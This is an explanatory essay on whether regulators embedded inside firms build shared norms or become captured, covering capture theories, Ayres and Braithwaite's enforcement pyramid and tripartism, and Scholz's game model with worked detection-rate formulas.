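# Cooperative and responsive regulation: whether regulators who work inside firms build shared norms or are captured

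## What it means for a regulator to work inside a firm

Most regulators learn what a firm is doing by visiting it or reading what it sends them. Embedded regulators work for long periods on the firm's premises or inside its systems, with access to its building and records, and see things that a visitor would miss. They are also in daily contact with the people whose work they must judge. Nuclear plants, large banks and aircraft factories all have some version of this arrangement, and in autumn 2026 some AI developers agreed to host outside evaluators.

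In an ordinary case, an inspector finds a violation, talks to the manager, agrees on a date for the repair and issues no penalty. This is forbearance, meaning that a regulator knows of a violation and chooses not to penalise it. The manager may respect the inspector, fix the fault within the week and report the next one unprompted, or may have learned that violations go unpunished. An outsider who saw only that visit could not tell which. Critics often assume the worse reading, as Gordon and Hafer (2014) observe at the start of *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, their work on coal mine safety. These critics accuse agencies of going easy on powerful firms, possibly against the agencies' own statutes. The usual name for that charge is regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator acts for the industry rather than the public.

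### Two styles of enforcement

Officials who follow a deterrence approach treat a broken rule as a wrong that merits a sanction, and expect firms to comply because violations cost more than they save. Officials who practise cooperative compliance try advice, negotiation and trust before imposing penalties. An inspector who holds back from penalising a violation is taking the cooperative approach, or at least appears to be.

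The classic account of cooperative regulation is Hawkins's *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), a 30-month field study of water pollution officers in Britain. Hawkins contrasted a conciliatory "compliance strategy", which relies on bargaining with polluters, with an accusatory "sanctioning strategy", which focuses on whether someone broke the law and whether the officer can catch the offender. A 1951 Act made polluters liable whether or not they meant to pollute, but officers prosecuted only as a last resort.

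*Compliance Without Coercion*, the Yale sociologist Albert Reiss's 1985 review of the book, describes what the officers did instead. The water authorities negotiated a separate discharge licence with each polluter. Officers then accepted some pollution above the ideal, provided it stayed within tolerable limits, did not attract public attention and did not encourage repeat violations. They were gentler with family farms, where repairs were expensive and the officers sympathised with the farmer. To get agreement, they threatened penalties and exaggerated their likelihood and severity, because the real penalties were light or someone else controlled them. Reiss took this as a warning to lawmakers that officers who have a duty to secure compliance but lack adequate means to do it will tend to misuse the authority they have.

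Hawkins's officers bluffed, but they only visited the firms they regulated. A manager who has worked alongside an inspector for three years has probably learned how seriously to take the inspector's threats, so a cooperative style that relies on exaggeration may not last when the inspector works inside the firm. This is an inference from the British material, which did not test it.

American critics in the same years were more worried about the opposite fault. In *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan (1982) describe a safety director at a large aluminium company, whom they call Al Schaefer. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, visited the company's plants 30 to 50 times a year. The company received about 225 citations annually and paid $25,000 in fines over seven years, or roughly $16 a citation. Schaefer complained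 instead about the cost of complying. One inspector applied a rule on exits from public gathering places to the lunchrooms beside a smelting line. The lunchrooms had cinder-block walls, and the plant had seen no molten metal accident of the relevant sort in 15 years. Adding a rear door to each of ten lunchrooms would cost $6,000 per room, and Schaefer said he could have bought more safety by spending the $60,000 elsewhere.

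Bardach and Kagan did not investigate the incident themselves, so it remains one manager's complaint. But they interviewed many officials and used those interviews to compose the reply an OSHA spokesman might have given. The reply is that OSHA and its state partners cover almost five million workplaces, and rules that fit every one would be far too long. A firm can apply for a variance if it protects its workers some other way. The agency does not let inspectors waive a rule on the spot, because that power would make them targets for manipulation, bribery and perhaps intimidation, and because not all of its 3,000 inspectors have the training or character for it.

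Bardach and Kagan think both men are right, because they distinguish between two levels of unreasonableness. A rule may do more good than harm across the whole economy and still produce many senseless results at particular sites. Avoiding those results takes an official who knows the site and has discretion to act on that knowledge. A resident inspector almost certainly knows the site, but the spokesman feared giving discretion to someone whom the firm sees every day. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite later tried to get the benefits of both styles by using them in sequence, in an "enforcement pyramid" that starts with persuasion and ends with loss of licence.

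### Four arrangements that people confuse

"Working inside the firm" covers jobs in which overseers have very different loyalties. For each job, it helps to ask who hires the overseer, where the pay comes from and who can end the assignment.

| Arrangement | Example | Employer | Source of pay | Who can remove the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident government inspector | A Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector with a permanent post at one US power plant | The agency | The agency, which raises most of its budget through fees on licence holders | The agency |
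| Visiting examiner | A bank examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks | The agency | The agency, which lives on assessments it charges to banks | The agency |
| Employee with delegated authority | An aircraft maker's engineer who approves design work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration | The firm | The firm | The firm can end the job; the agency can withdraw the authority |
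| Hosted private evaluator | An outside assessor with a desk and internal access at an AI company | A private or non-profit organisation | That organisation's funders or clients, sometimes the firm itself | The assessor's employer, or the firm by ending access |

Government examiners are not always fully separate from the banks they supervise. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) notes that the main regulator of each of the largest banks typically keeps a group of its own employees on site. A government salary does not fully protect examiners' independence either. Banks cannot dismiss their examiners, but before the 2008 crisis some lenders had a weaker form of that power, because they could choose which agency supervised them and the agencies depended on their fees. Kwak describes one of these agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision, as apparently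 courting fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax regulation.

Delegation of this kind is more than a century old. The Locomotive Inspection Act of 1911 required American railroads to inspect their own boilers and parts, using staff and test procedures that federal inspectors certified and supervised. Of the overseers in the table, an inspector employed by the firm has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding, because the firm controls his whole livelihood. The private evaluator has a different weakness, which is that the firm can stop the visits if no statute backs the arrangement.

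### What counts as capture

The oldest worry about how time affects regulators is that agencies decline as they age. *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein 1955) described a life cycle for American commissions. Public anger leads to the creation of a commission, which spends its youth fighting the industry. The public then loses interest, the commission settles into routine, and in old age it protects the firms it was meant to control. As evidence, Bernstein cited an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney wrote that the older such a body gets, the more it will incline to "the business and railroad view of things".

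In George Stigler's 1971 theory, an industry acquires regulation from the start, rather than gaining control of an agency as it ages. The regulation chiefly benefits the industry, for instance by keeping out competitors. Stigler was willing to infer a policy's purpose from who gained by it.

Both accounts leave the designer of an inspection scheme little to do, and both have drawn serious objections. Weingast (1978) argued that the cycle can reverse, with a captured agency reviving if a broad group of voters starts to reward politicians for acting on an issue. The economist Roger Noll objected to Stigler's method in 1989 on the grounds that every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014) make this objection central to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They also give the Olney letter less weight, because it records one interested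 observer's prediction and is not direct evidence of what the commission later did.

Carpenter and Moss want a stricter test. Capture, as they define it, is a process in which the industry's own intent and action turn regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
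- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Applying this to the inspector who let the violation go requires a measure of the public interest. One might use the purpose of the statute, as Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication. One would then need evidence, which a single visit could not supply, that the inspector's leniency over many visits left people with less protection than the statute was meant to provide, and that the firm set out to get that leniency.

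Two of their distinctions are useful for judging inspectors on site. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation. So a partly captured inspector may be worth keeping. They also distinguish the capture that Bernstein and Stigler feared, which shields established firms from competitors, from "corrosive capture", which makes rules or their enforcement less stringent and cheaper for firms. Corrosive capture is the relevant kind for an inspector on a factory floor, who cannot grant a firm a monopoly but can leave violations unrecorded.

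The test is hard to pass. Carpenter and Moss think the abolished Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the US airline business, comes closest among American cases, but even there they find industry intent hard to prove. That standard is proper for a scholar or a prosecutor, but it seems too strict for someone setting up an inspection scheme, because the damage will be old by the time intent is proved. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, defined capture more loosely as a regulator acting in the industry's interest rather than the public's, without mentioning the industry's intent. The looser definition is better for that review's purpose, which was to find weaknesses that might allow capture.

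### Capture without a bribe

Kwak asks why US bank regulators mostly adopted the positions that banks favoured in the two decades before the financial crisis. Many officials seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets served the public, a respectable view at the time, and bribes and job offers do not explain a sincere belief. He attributes the pattern to cultural capture, which works through three channels and in which shared, mostly unspoken understandings lead a regulator to serve the industry's ends.

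Identity leads people to side with those they count as part of their own group. In one experiment that Kwak cites, trainee Swiss army officers randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others. Status leads people to defer to those who rank above them, even when the ranking has nothing to do with the question at hand. Players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the label was effectively random. Relationships make it unpleasant to harm someone one will meet again. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who could watch them from behind, but only when their shifts overlapped substantially.

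None of the people in these experiments were regulators, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. His direct evidence about officials on site is one story, which is weak evidence for a theory. In 2010 a team from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, and an executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Still, a permanent posting would strengthen the pressures found in the experiments, because an inspector sees the plant manager every morning and may never meet the people who live downwind.

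These channels of influence need not favour industry. Kwak contrasts the bank agencies with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and see that as part of who they are. Before 2010, no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main job, so few people joined one to defend consumers.

Identity and relationships also affect how we should judge the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it regulates. Critics often argue that an official who hopes for a job at a bank will treat that bank leniently. Kwak adds that the revolving door also influences officials who don't want such a job, because they now deal with former colleagues who represent the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. The revolving door also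 has defenders. When Senator James Couzens proposed in 1934 to bar federal bank examiners from bank jobs for two years after they left, supervisory officials objected that the ban would wreck morale, and he dropped the proposal. Some economists now argue that banks hire former supervisors to reduce risk, and that these hires bring good practices with them.

Carpenter and Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's chapter, apply their usual standard to cultural capture, which requires that the shift harm the public and result from deliberate effort by firms. An inspector who becomes lenient because he likes the people he works with is not captured in their sense if nobody planned it, though the plant is no safer than if someone had.

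### Two hypotheses about contact

One hypothesis is that regular contact between regulators and firms improves compliance. The sociologist Errol Meidinger described regulators and firms as a community whose members influence one another and want one another's respect. The desire for respect can influence the firm as well as the inspector. If it does, managers come to treat the rules as their own standards, report faults that an occasional visitor would never find, and need few penalties because they commit few violations.

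The rival hypothesis is that contact with the firm gradually weakens enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the simplest explanation, that regulators cooperate because they want to avoid conflict at work. On this view, the inspector overlooks one fault, then a slightly larger one, and managers learn how much the inspector will actually tolerate.

The shared-norms and capture hypotheses both predict cordial relations and few fines, but they differ on how many violations actually occur. The inspector's own reports are poor evidence of that number, because an effective inspector and a captured one may both report no violations.

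## Choosing when to persuade and when to punish

An inspector who finds a fault usually has to respond without knowing whether the manager was cheating, careless or unaware of the rule. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that the inspector does not need to know, and should begin as though the firm were acting in good faith, then become harsher or gentler depending on what it does next. They call this approach responsive regulation, and many governments have since adopted versions of it. Ayres is a law professor and economist, and Braithwaite is a criminologist who has watched inspectors at work in coal mines and nursing homes.

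### Why persuasion comes first

Punishment takes time away from inspection. A mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. Firms that face prosecution also learn to look for loopholes. The state then writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors check for small, visible breaches and miss deeper faults in how managers run the plant.

Their case depends largely on what motivates managers. Braithwaite and his colleagues interviewed executives in several industries and sat in on inspections. Many managers complied with rules that cost them money, even where the legal risk of ignoring them was close to zero. In places where the state never prosecuted nursing homes, inspectors still got owners to agree to expensive changes. Managers like these resent inspectors who treat them as crooks, and some stop trying. One administrator complained that the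 nurses from a rival agency "always assume the worst".

Ayres and Braithwaite partly agree with cynics that managers tell inspectors what inspectors want to hear. One inspector told Braithwaite that she liked to remind owners that everyone in the room cared about the residents. She knew this was often false, but no owner was going to say so. Ayres and Braithwaite think the pretence is useful, because an owner who has just claimed to care about the residents finds it awkward to refuse a repair.

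They also draw on psychology, where over 50 studies had found that rewards, deadlines and surveillance, when people experience them as controlling, weaken the wish to do the task once the pressure stops. Much of this research used children and students, so it may not carry over to plant managers. If it does, it is a concern for plans to put an inspector on site, since a resident inspector is a constant form of surveillance. The inspector's behavior would then matter even more than a visiting inspector's.

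Persuasion alone would fail too, because some firms would exploit it. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, thought that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5 percent. These figures are one administrator's impression, but they explain why Ayres and Braithwaite think punishment matters even to firms that are never punished.

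A friendly inspector also learns more from the firm's staff. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director take the inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. Such informants partly want to do right and partly want to be on good terms with the agency if it ever punishes someone, so they would have less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone. For an inspector who works at the site every day, these tips may be the main benefit of being there.

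### Climbing the pyramid and coming back down

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's possible responses in an enforcement pyramid. The width of each layer stands for the share of enforcement that happens there. In their example the steps, from the base up, are:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. a plant shutdown or temporary suspension of the licence
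6. permanent loss of the licence

These steps might suit workplace safety or pollution control, but other fields would need different ones. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up when the firm fails to respond or exploits the regulator's patience. Before each move, the regulator should give the firm plenty of warning and enough time to comply, and it should go no higher than compliance requires. Firms then see the agency as both fair and determined.

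Once the firm reforms, the regulator returns to persuasion and treats the firm's responsible side as though it had been the real one all along. The regulator should still remember what happened. Ayres and Braithwaite take this idea from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who pictured politics as a series of separate episodes and advised players to forgive between episodes but never forget. A nursing home inspection is one such episode. The team visits, negotiates a report and a plan of action, returns to check on the repairs, and then stays away for a year or two. Goodin also saw merit in answering each offence with several rounds of retaliation. Ayres and Braithwaite reject this for governments, because a state loses legitimacy if it keeps punishing a firm that now obeys the law.

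A resident inspector has no such break, so grievances and favours carry over from one week to the next. Anyone who sets up a permanent posting could create a break, for instance with an annual review at which the agency formally closes old cases. This suggestion is an inference from Goodin's argument, and nobody in this literature appears to have tried it.

The middle steps make the threats believable. Some agencies have only one serious power, such as taking a television station off the air, and it is so drastic that they can hardly ever use it. Broadcasters know this, so they can ignore the agency unless a violation is outrageous. The middle steps also discourage stalling. If a firm can negotiate over each violation, it saves money by waiting for a better deal, even when complying would cost less than the eventual penalty. Waiting no longer saves money once each refusal brings a heavier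 penalty and more frequent inspections.

The threat of severe penalties is supposed to let regulators do most of their work through persuasion. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, for example, and the Life Insurance Commissioner could close an insurer. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that they could rely on persuasion because everyone knew what they could do. The book acknowledges that the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency might leave its powers unused because it doesn't need them or because the industry has captured it, and the Australian data fit both explanations.

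What firms believe about an agency's power can matter as much as the power itself. The pollution officers Hawkins studied relied on this when they exaggerated the penalties a polluter faced. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal instead understated his agency's power, telling the press that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger", although it still had strong powers in other matters. The book judges OSHA most harshly, because it constantly fined firms small amounts and had no serious sanction in reserve, which annoyed firms without frightening them.

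Ayres and Braithwaite admit two exceptions to starting with persuasion. A profit-seeking firm that will never meet the regulator again, such as a foreign trader passing once through customs, has no reason to return a favour. And a few owners are so hostile that neither kindness nor fines will move them. Some inspectors remembered nursing home owners who let the state close them down rather than take orders. A regulator needs sanctions that stop such people from operating.

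They describe a second pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it can require each firm to write its own rules, which the government then approves and enforces. The next step is ordinary government rules with penalties at the regulator's discretion, and the last is rules with automatic penalties. The threat of moving up gives honest firms and their trade association a reason to discipline the others.

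### The game behind the pyramid

The reasoning goes back to *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984), which treats regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Scholz based his example on two Californian pollution cases. In one district, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the scrubber the law required, and the change cut pollution more than the scrubber would have. In another district, a similar rule led to years of litigation and an expensive scrubber, which the firm ran as inefficiently as it could. Scholz put rough figures on both cases and invented the other two outcomes, in which only one side cooperates.

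| | Agency trusts the firm | Agency enforces the letter of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed a year; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

In the top right cell, the firm spends money on a better process and the agency then requires it to install the scrubber as well. If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, no matter what the agency does, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, no matter what the firm does. So they end up in the bottom right cell, although both would prefer the top left.

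Repeated meetings can change this. Scholz recommends that the agency play tit for tat, a strategy made famous by the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. The agency trusts the firm at first. After that, it trusts the firm if the firm complied in the previous round and punishes it if it evaded. A firm that evades gains in one round and is punished in the next. Complying is the better choice for any firm that cares enough about the future. How much it cares depends on its cost of capital and on how likely it thinks another round is. With the figures in the table, a firm must value a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today. Corporations at the time had a cost of capital of around 18 to 20 percent, which Scholz converted to a value of about 80 cents, well above the minimum. A firm close to bankruptcy might value next year's dollar at less than 50 cents.

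### How often the inspector has to catch the firm

Scholz assumed that by the end of each round both sides know what the other did. Inspectors seldom know this about a firm, and regulators place them on site so that they can learn more. A small change to the game shows how much detection matters. This result is derived in the spirit of Scholz's model, but he did not publish it.

Suppose a firm earns T in each period if it evades while the regulator trusts it, R if it complies while the regulator trusts it, and P if it evades while the regulator punishes it, with T > R > P. A payoff one period from now is worth δ times the same payoff today, with 0 < δ < 1. The regulator detects evasion with probability p in each period, and after detecting it punishes the firm in every later period.

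A firm that always complies earns R in every period, worth in total

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Call the total value of evading V. The firm earns T now. In the next period there is a chance p that the regulator has caught it, which leaves it with P forever, worth P / (1 − δ). Otherwise it is back where it started and can expect V again. So

V = T + δ[pP / (1 − δ) + (1 − p)V]

Solving for V gives

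V = [T + δpP / (1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)]

Compliance is the better choice when R / (1 − δ) is at least as large as V. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p leaves

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)]

If, for illustration, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is (0.2 × 2) / (0.8 × 2) = 0.25, so the firm complies only if the regulator catches evasion at least a quarter of the time. If detection is certain, the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), which is what Scholz found for a firm choosing between always complying and always evading.

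In practice, p is the probability that the inspector both notices the evasion and acts on it. An inspector on site might notice 80 percent of evasions but let three quarters of them pass, so only 20 percent would be punished, which is below the threshold. An outside inspector who noticed 30 percent and penalised every one would do better. Posting an inspector inside the firm helps only if the gain in knowledge outweighs any loss of willingness to act. Even that knowledge may fade as the posting goes on.

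The formula also shows how the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid can make up for a low detection rate, so long as firms believe the regulator will impose them. If a harsher penalty lowers P from 1 to −1, the required detection rate halves from 25 to 12.5 percent. If the penalty is mild and P is 2, the required rate is 50 percent.

Assuming permanent punishment simplifies the calculation, but Ayres and Braithwaite recommend the opposite. Suppose the regulator punishes the firm for k periods and then trusts it again. The firm now loses only a share, 1 − δᵏ, of what it would have lost under permanent punishment, so the required detection rate is the old one divided by that share. With the same numbers and three periods of punishment, the regulator must catch evasion about 51 percent of the time. With one period, even certain detection doesn't deter evasion, because the firm profits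 by repeatedly evading and taking the punishment. Tit for tat avoids this problem because, to regain trust, the firm must comply for a round while the agency is still strict, which is the firm's worst outcome in the table above.

### When the inspector starts to care about the firm

Both cooperation of this kind and corruption need the same people to meet repeatedly. In the Australian study, agencies were less likely to prosecute if they regulated a small number of firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, or hired many of their inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite note that these findings could be evidence of cooperation or of capture. They compare the problem to police corruption, which is more common among vice officers, who deal with the same lawbreakers for years, than among officers who chase burglars. Agencies usually respond by rotating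 their staff, which makes capture harder but also breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

To separate good effects of familiarity from bad ones, the book adds capture to Scholz's game. An uncaptured inspector cares only about what the public gets from regulation and gives no weight to the firm's profits. A partly captured inspector gives the firm's interests a weight α, between 0 and 1:

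inspector's payoff = (1 − α) × public's payoff + α × firm's payoff

A sympathetic inspector finds it easier to tolerate cheating, which is bad for the public. But sympathy also makes the inspector less willing to demand more from a firm that has kept its side of the bargain, as the agency in the example did when it demanded the scrubber as well. Which effect is larger depends on where the two sides started. The book distinguishes three forms of capture.

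| Form of capture | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Firm complies and the inspector trusts it | Firm evades and the inspector lets it | The public loses more than the firm gains |
| Neutral, which the book calls "zero-sum" | Firm evades and the inspector punishes it | Firm evades and the inspector lets it | The firm gains and the public loses; the total may rise or fall |
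| Efficient | Firm evades and the inspector punishes it | Firm complies and the inspector trusts it | Both gain |

Neither label for the middle form is quite right, because the firm's gain need not equal the public's loss. Ayres and Braithwaite expect the public's loss to be larger in fields such as pollution, and they object to this form anyway because it rewards firms that cheat at the expense of honest ones. Carpenter and Moss would not count efficient capture as capture, because they require that policy move away from the public interest.

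The book gives formulas for how much sympathy it takes to produce each effect. If the public's payoffs mirror the firm's, and S is what a player gets after trusting someone who cheats, the inspector tolerates evasion once α exceeds (P − S) / (T − S) and stops squeezing cooperative firms once α exceeds (T − R) / (T − S). With the earlier numbers and S = 0, those thresholds are 0.2 and 0.4, so an inspector who gradually grows more sympathetic to the firm would start to overlook cheating well before becoming more reasonable toward firms that comply. With R = 4 and P = 2, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2, so an inspector with moderate sympathy, between those values, stops squeezing cooperative firms without tolerating evasion.

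No agency could measure α in a real inspector, so these results can't be used to decide how friendly inspectors should be. They do show that α controls both effects and that raising it is risky. The book proposes working on the two effects separately, through the opinion of colleagues. Inspectors should lose their peers' respect if they harass a firm that cooperates or let a cheating firm go unpunished. A visiting inspector who returns to the office each evening hears colleagues' opinions often, while a resident inspector mostly hears the opinions of people at the plant.

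### Giving a third party a seat

Ayres and Braithwaite's other remedy is tripartism, which brings a public interest group into the relationship between the firm and its regulator. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the two, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the firm. They use "public interest group" loosely. For workplace safety they have a trade union in mind, and for car quality it might even be the trade association of car rental companies, which want cars that work.

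Workplace safety is their simplest case. An elected worker representative walks round the plant with the inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the visit, and receives the report and any later letters. If the inspector ignores a dangerous machine, the representative can take the firm to court. Most Australian states had recently moved towards this arrangement, and Victoria had about 14,000 safety representatives and 200 government inspectors.

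The third party makes capture more costly for the firm. A firm that wants to evade the rules must win over the inspector and every group with the power to sue, because one hostile group can undo the arrangement. If each costs the same amount L to win over and there are N groups, the total is (N + 1)L, while the firm's gain from evading stays the same. With the illustrative numbers, a firm that stops complying gains 2 in each period. If it has to win over only the inspector, at a cost of 0.8, evading is worthwhile. Two groups that each cost the same amount raise the total to 2.4, and the firm does better to comply. Some activists may be impossible to win over at any cost, and the book gives the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as an example.

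Tripartism also raises the chance that evasion leads to punishment. The inspector in the earlier example noticed 80 percent of evasions and penalised a quarter of those, so p was 20 percent. If a union representative who reads the same reports secures penalties in one in ten of the cases the inspector let pass, p rises to 26 percent and compliance becomes the better choice. The group may also notice things an official would miss. If a nursing home promises to stop serving cold dinners, the residents will know within a day whether it has kept the promise.

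### Who guards the public interest group

A firm can court a union official or an environmental campaigner just as it courts an inspector. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to guard against this, because appointing someone to watch the group would mean appointing someone else to watch the watcher, and so on without end. The group's members elect its representative and can see the same information the representative sees. Rivals inside the group, and other groups that want its seat, have a reason to expose a deal that betrays the members. This can work even if few people pay attention. Few consumers read the reports that the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations' delegates brought back from government committees, but enough did to remove a delegate occasionally.

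This defence is weakest with embedded regulators, where it would be most useful. It needs a group's members to see what their representative sees, but much of what an embedded regulator learns is secret. American bank examiners, for example, must keep their reports on individual banks confidential. A group's delegate could still swear secrecy and be let in, but the firm could befriend the delegate too, and nobody outside could tell whether the delegate was doing the job.

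Firms worry more about the opposite problem, a group that fights every deal. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups causes this behaviour. In the game, a group that cannot see whether a firm is complying does best by attacking every time, because an attack gets more out of the firm whether or not the firm is honest. Groups without real influence also need dramatic victories to show their members. A group with full information and a place in the negotiations can tell honest firms from dishonest ones and has something to lose if talks break down. If it goes to court anyway, it has to convince a judge despite contrary evidence from both the firm and the agency.

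They do report one contrary finding. In a later study of 34 American states, Scholz found that OSHA enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. But the study measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor. Filing a complaint is also very different from taking part in negotiations, so the result is weak evidence about tripartism.

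The studies of actual worker representatives that the book cites suggest that the third party is usually too weak. On joint safety committees at American construction sites, worker members sometimes gave way when a superintendent announced a decision without giving reasons. The book therefore proposes that the state pay for lawyers and technical advisers, since legal rights are little use to people who cannot afford to exercise them. It gives less attention to the fact that the state would gain some influence over the advisers it pays.

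### What the critics object to

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, doubt that one sequence suits every firm. Both are legal scholars at the London School of Economics, and they had studied enforcement at Britain's environment and food ministry. They point out that competition or an industry's habits may influence a firm far more than the regulator does. If the regulator already knows that one group of firms causes most of a problem and ignores advice, advising them again wastes time. They would let the regulator start higher up the pyramid for such firms, at least where identifying them takes few resources.

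Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated part of this. They thought regulators would often misjudge firms, since the same company can look unscrupulous one month and responsible the next, sometimes only because the inspector is dealing with a different manager. A regulator who starts with persuasion loses one round if the firm turns out to be bad, but starting with punishment may turn a good firm into a bad one.

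Both arguments are stronger for an embedded regulator. An inspector who has spent two years in a plant knows its managers well and can easily tell good firms from bad ones. But that judgement of character is also the one friendship is most likely to distort. A sensible compromise would be to decide where on the pyramid to start from the firm's record of violations, rather than from the inspector's impression of its managers.

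The complaint about resources is harder to answer. Baldwin and Black describe the enforcement of fishing quotas in England, where the boats move around, the landing sites are scattered along the coast, and the budget covers inspecting only a small proportion of vessels and catches. Nobody knew how many violations inspectors missed. Regulators can use the pyramid to decide how to respond to a violation they have found, but it gives much less help with finding one. A regulator in this position does not know p, has reason to think it is low, and may not have the staff to escalate even when it catches someone.

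Ayres and Braithwaite can reply that persuasion is cheap and leaves more money for inspections. They also recommend penalties that the offender helps to carry out. For example, America's Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay independent lawyers to investigate them and publish the findings. Braithwaite later suggested that a weak regulator, such as one in a poor country, could escalate by getting other organisations to press the firm. These methods make escalation cheaper, but a regulator still has to detect the violation first. In theory, a heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, as the formula shows. In practice, the book's own argument about drastic sanctions implies a limit on how heavy the penalty can be, because firms will not believe in one that no politician would allow.

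Baldwin and Black add that it may be hard to come back down the pyramid, since punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on. Tripartism offers some help, because an inspector who has to impose a fine can explain to the manager that the union would have sued otherwise. This can keep them on reasonable terms, but only if the union really would have sued.

The Dutch sociologist Peter Mascini argued in 2013 that the pyramid's popularity had crowded out the book's normative argument about democracy. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted citizens to take part, through tripartism, in decisions about the risks they bear. Regulators found the pyramid's escalating penalties easier to adopt than a plan to share their power.

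Braithwaite has since said that listening to the people involved matters more than the pyramid, but this does not undo the earlier selective reading of the book. The book made such reading easy, because its introduction invites readers to read a single chapter on its own. Yet the chapter on the pyramid ends by warning that a regulator with so much discretion might abuse it or be captured, and it refers readers to the chapter on tripartism for a remedy. An agency that adopts only the pyramid gains the discretion without the safeguard. The omission matters most when an inspector works inside a firm, because almost nobody else can see the inspector's decisions to forgive.

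The last objection, from Baldwin and Black, is that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels when a first violation could be catastrophic. They mention the reply that persuasion should still come first where possible, because people comply more willingly with a regulator they consider fair. That is a poor answer if the violation could release radiation or bring down an aircraft. Tit for tat lets every cheat succeed once before the regulator retaliates, so it makes sense only if that one success is tolerable and there will be a next round.

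The approach can still work if the regulator applies it to violations that come before a disaster, such as a skipped test or a falsified maintenance log. Those violations recur, each does limited harm, and an on-site inspector is well placed to notice them. The regulator can also stop a danger without punishing anyone for it. An inspector might order a reactor to shut down within the hour and still treat the operator's mistake as an honest one. For the worst hazards, a firm should need permission before it acts. The drug and vehicle safety agencies among the Australian "benign big guns" could withhold that permission, keeping a product off the market even after its maker had spent heavily on developing it.

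## Checking whether cooperative enforcement improves compliance

If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, firms whose inspectors start with persuasion and keep penalties in reserve should break fewer rules than firms whose inspectors start with fines. A clean test would assign gentle and strict inspectors to firms at random and have someone else count the violations. Most researchers instead compare firms that already have gentle or strict inspectors, and they measure compliance from inspectors' reports or managers' self-reports. Their results mostly favour a mixture of help and threat over either one alone, but the effects are modest, and some may not be caused by the inspectors' approach.

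### Trust and detection in nursing homes

Braithwaite tested parts of the theory himself. In the late 1980s, when the Australian government was inspecting nursing homes against national standards of care, he and the sociologist Toni Makkai interviewed the directors of 410 homes and compared their answers with the homes' official compliance records.

In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) asked whether an inspector's trust creates goodwill that improves compliance. Compliance improved in nursing homes where managers felt that inspectors trusted them. But inspectors were more distrustful, and intervened more, at homes at risk of slipping into poor care. If one of those homes later got worse, the inspectors' distrust may have caused the decline, or they may have correctly predicted it.

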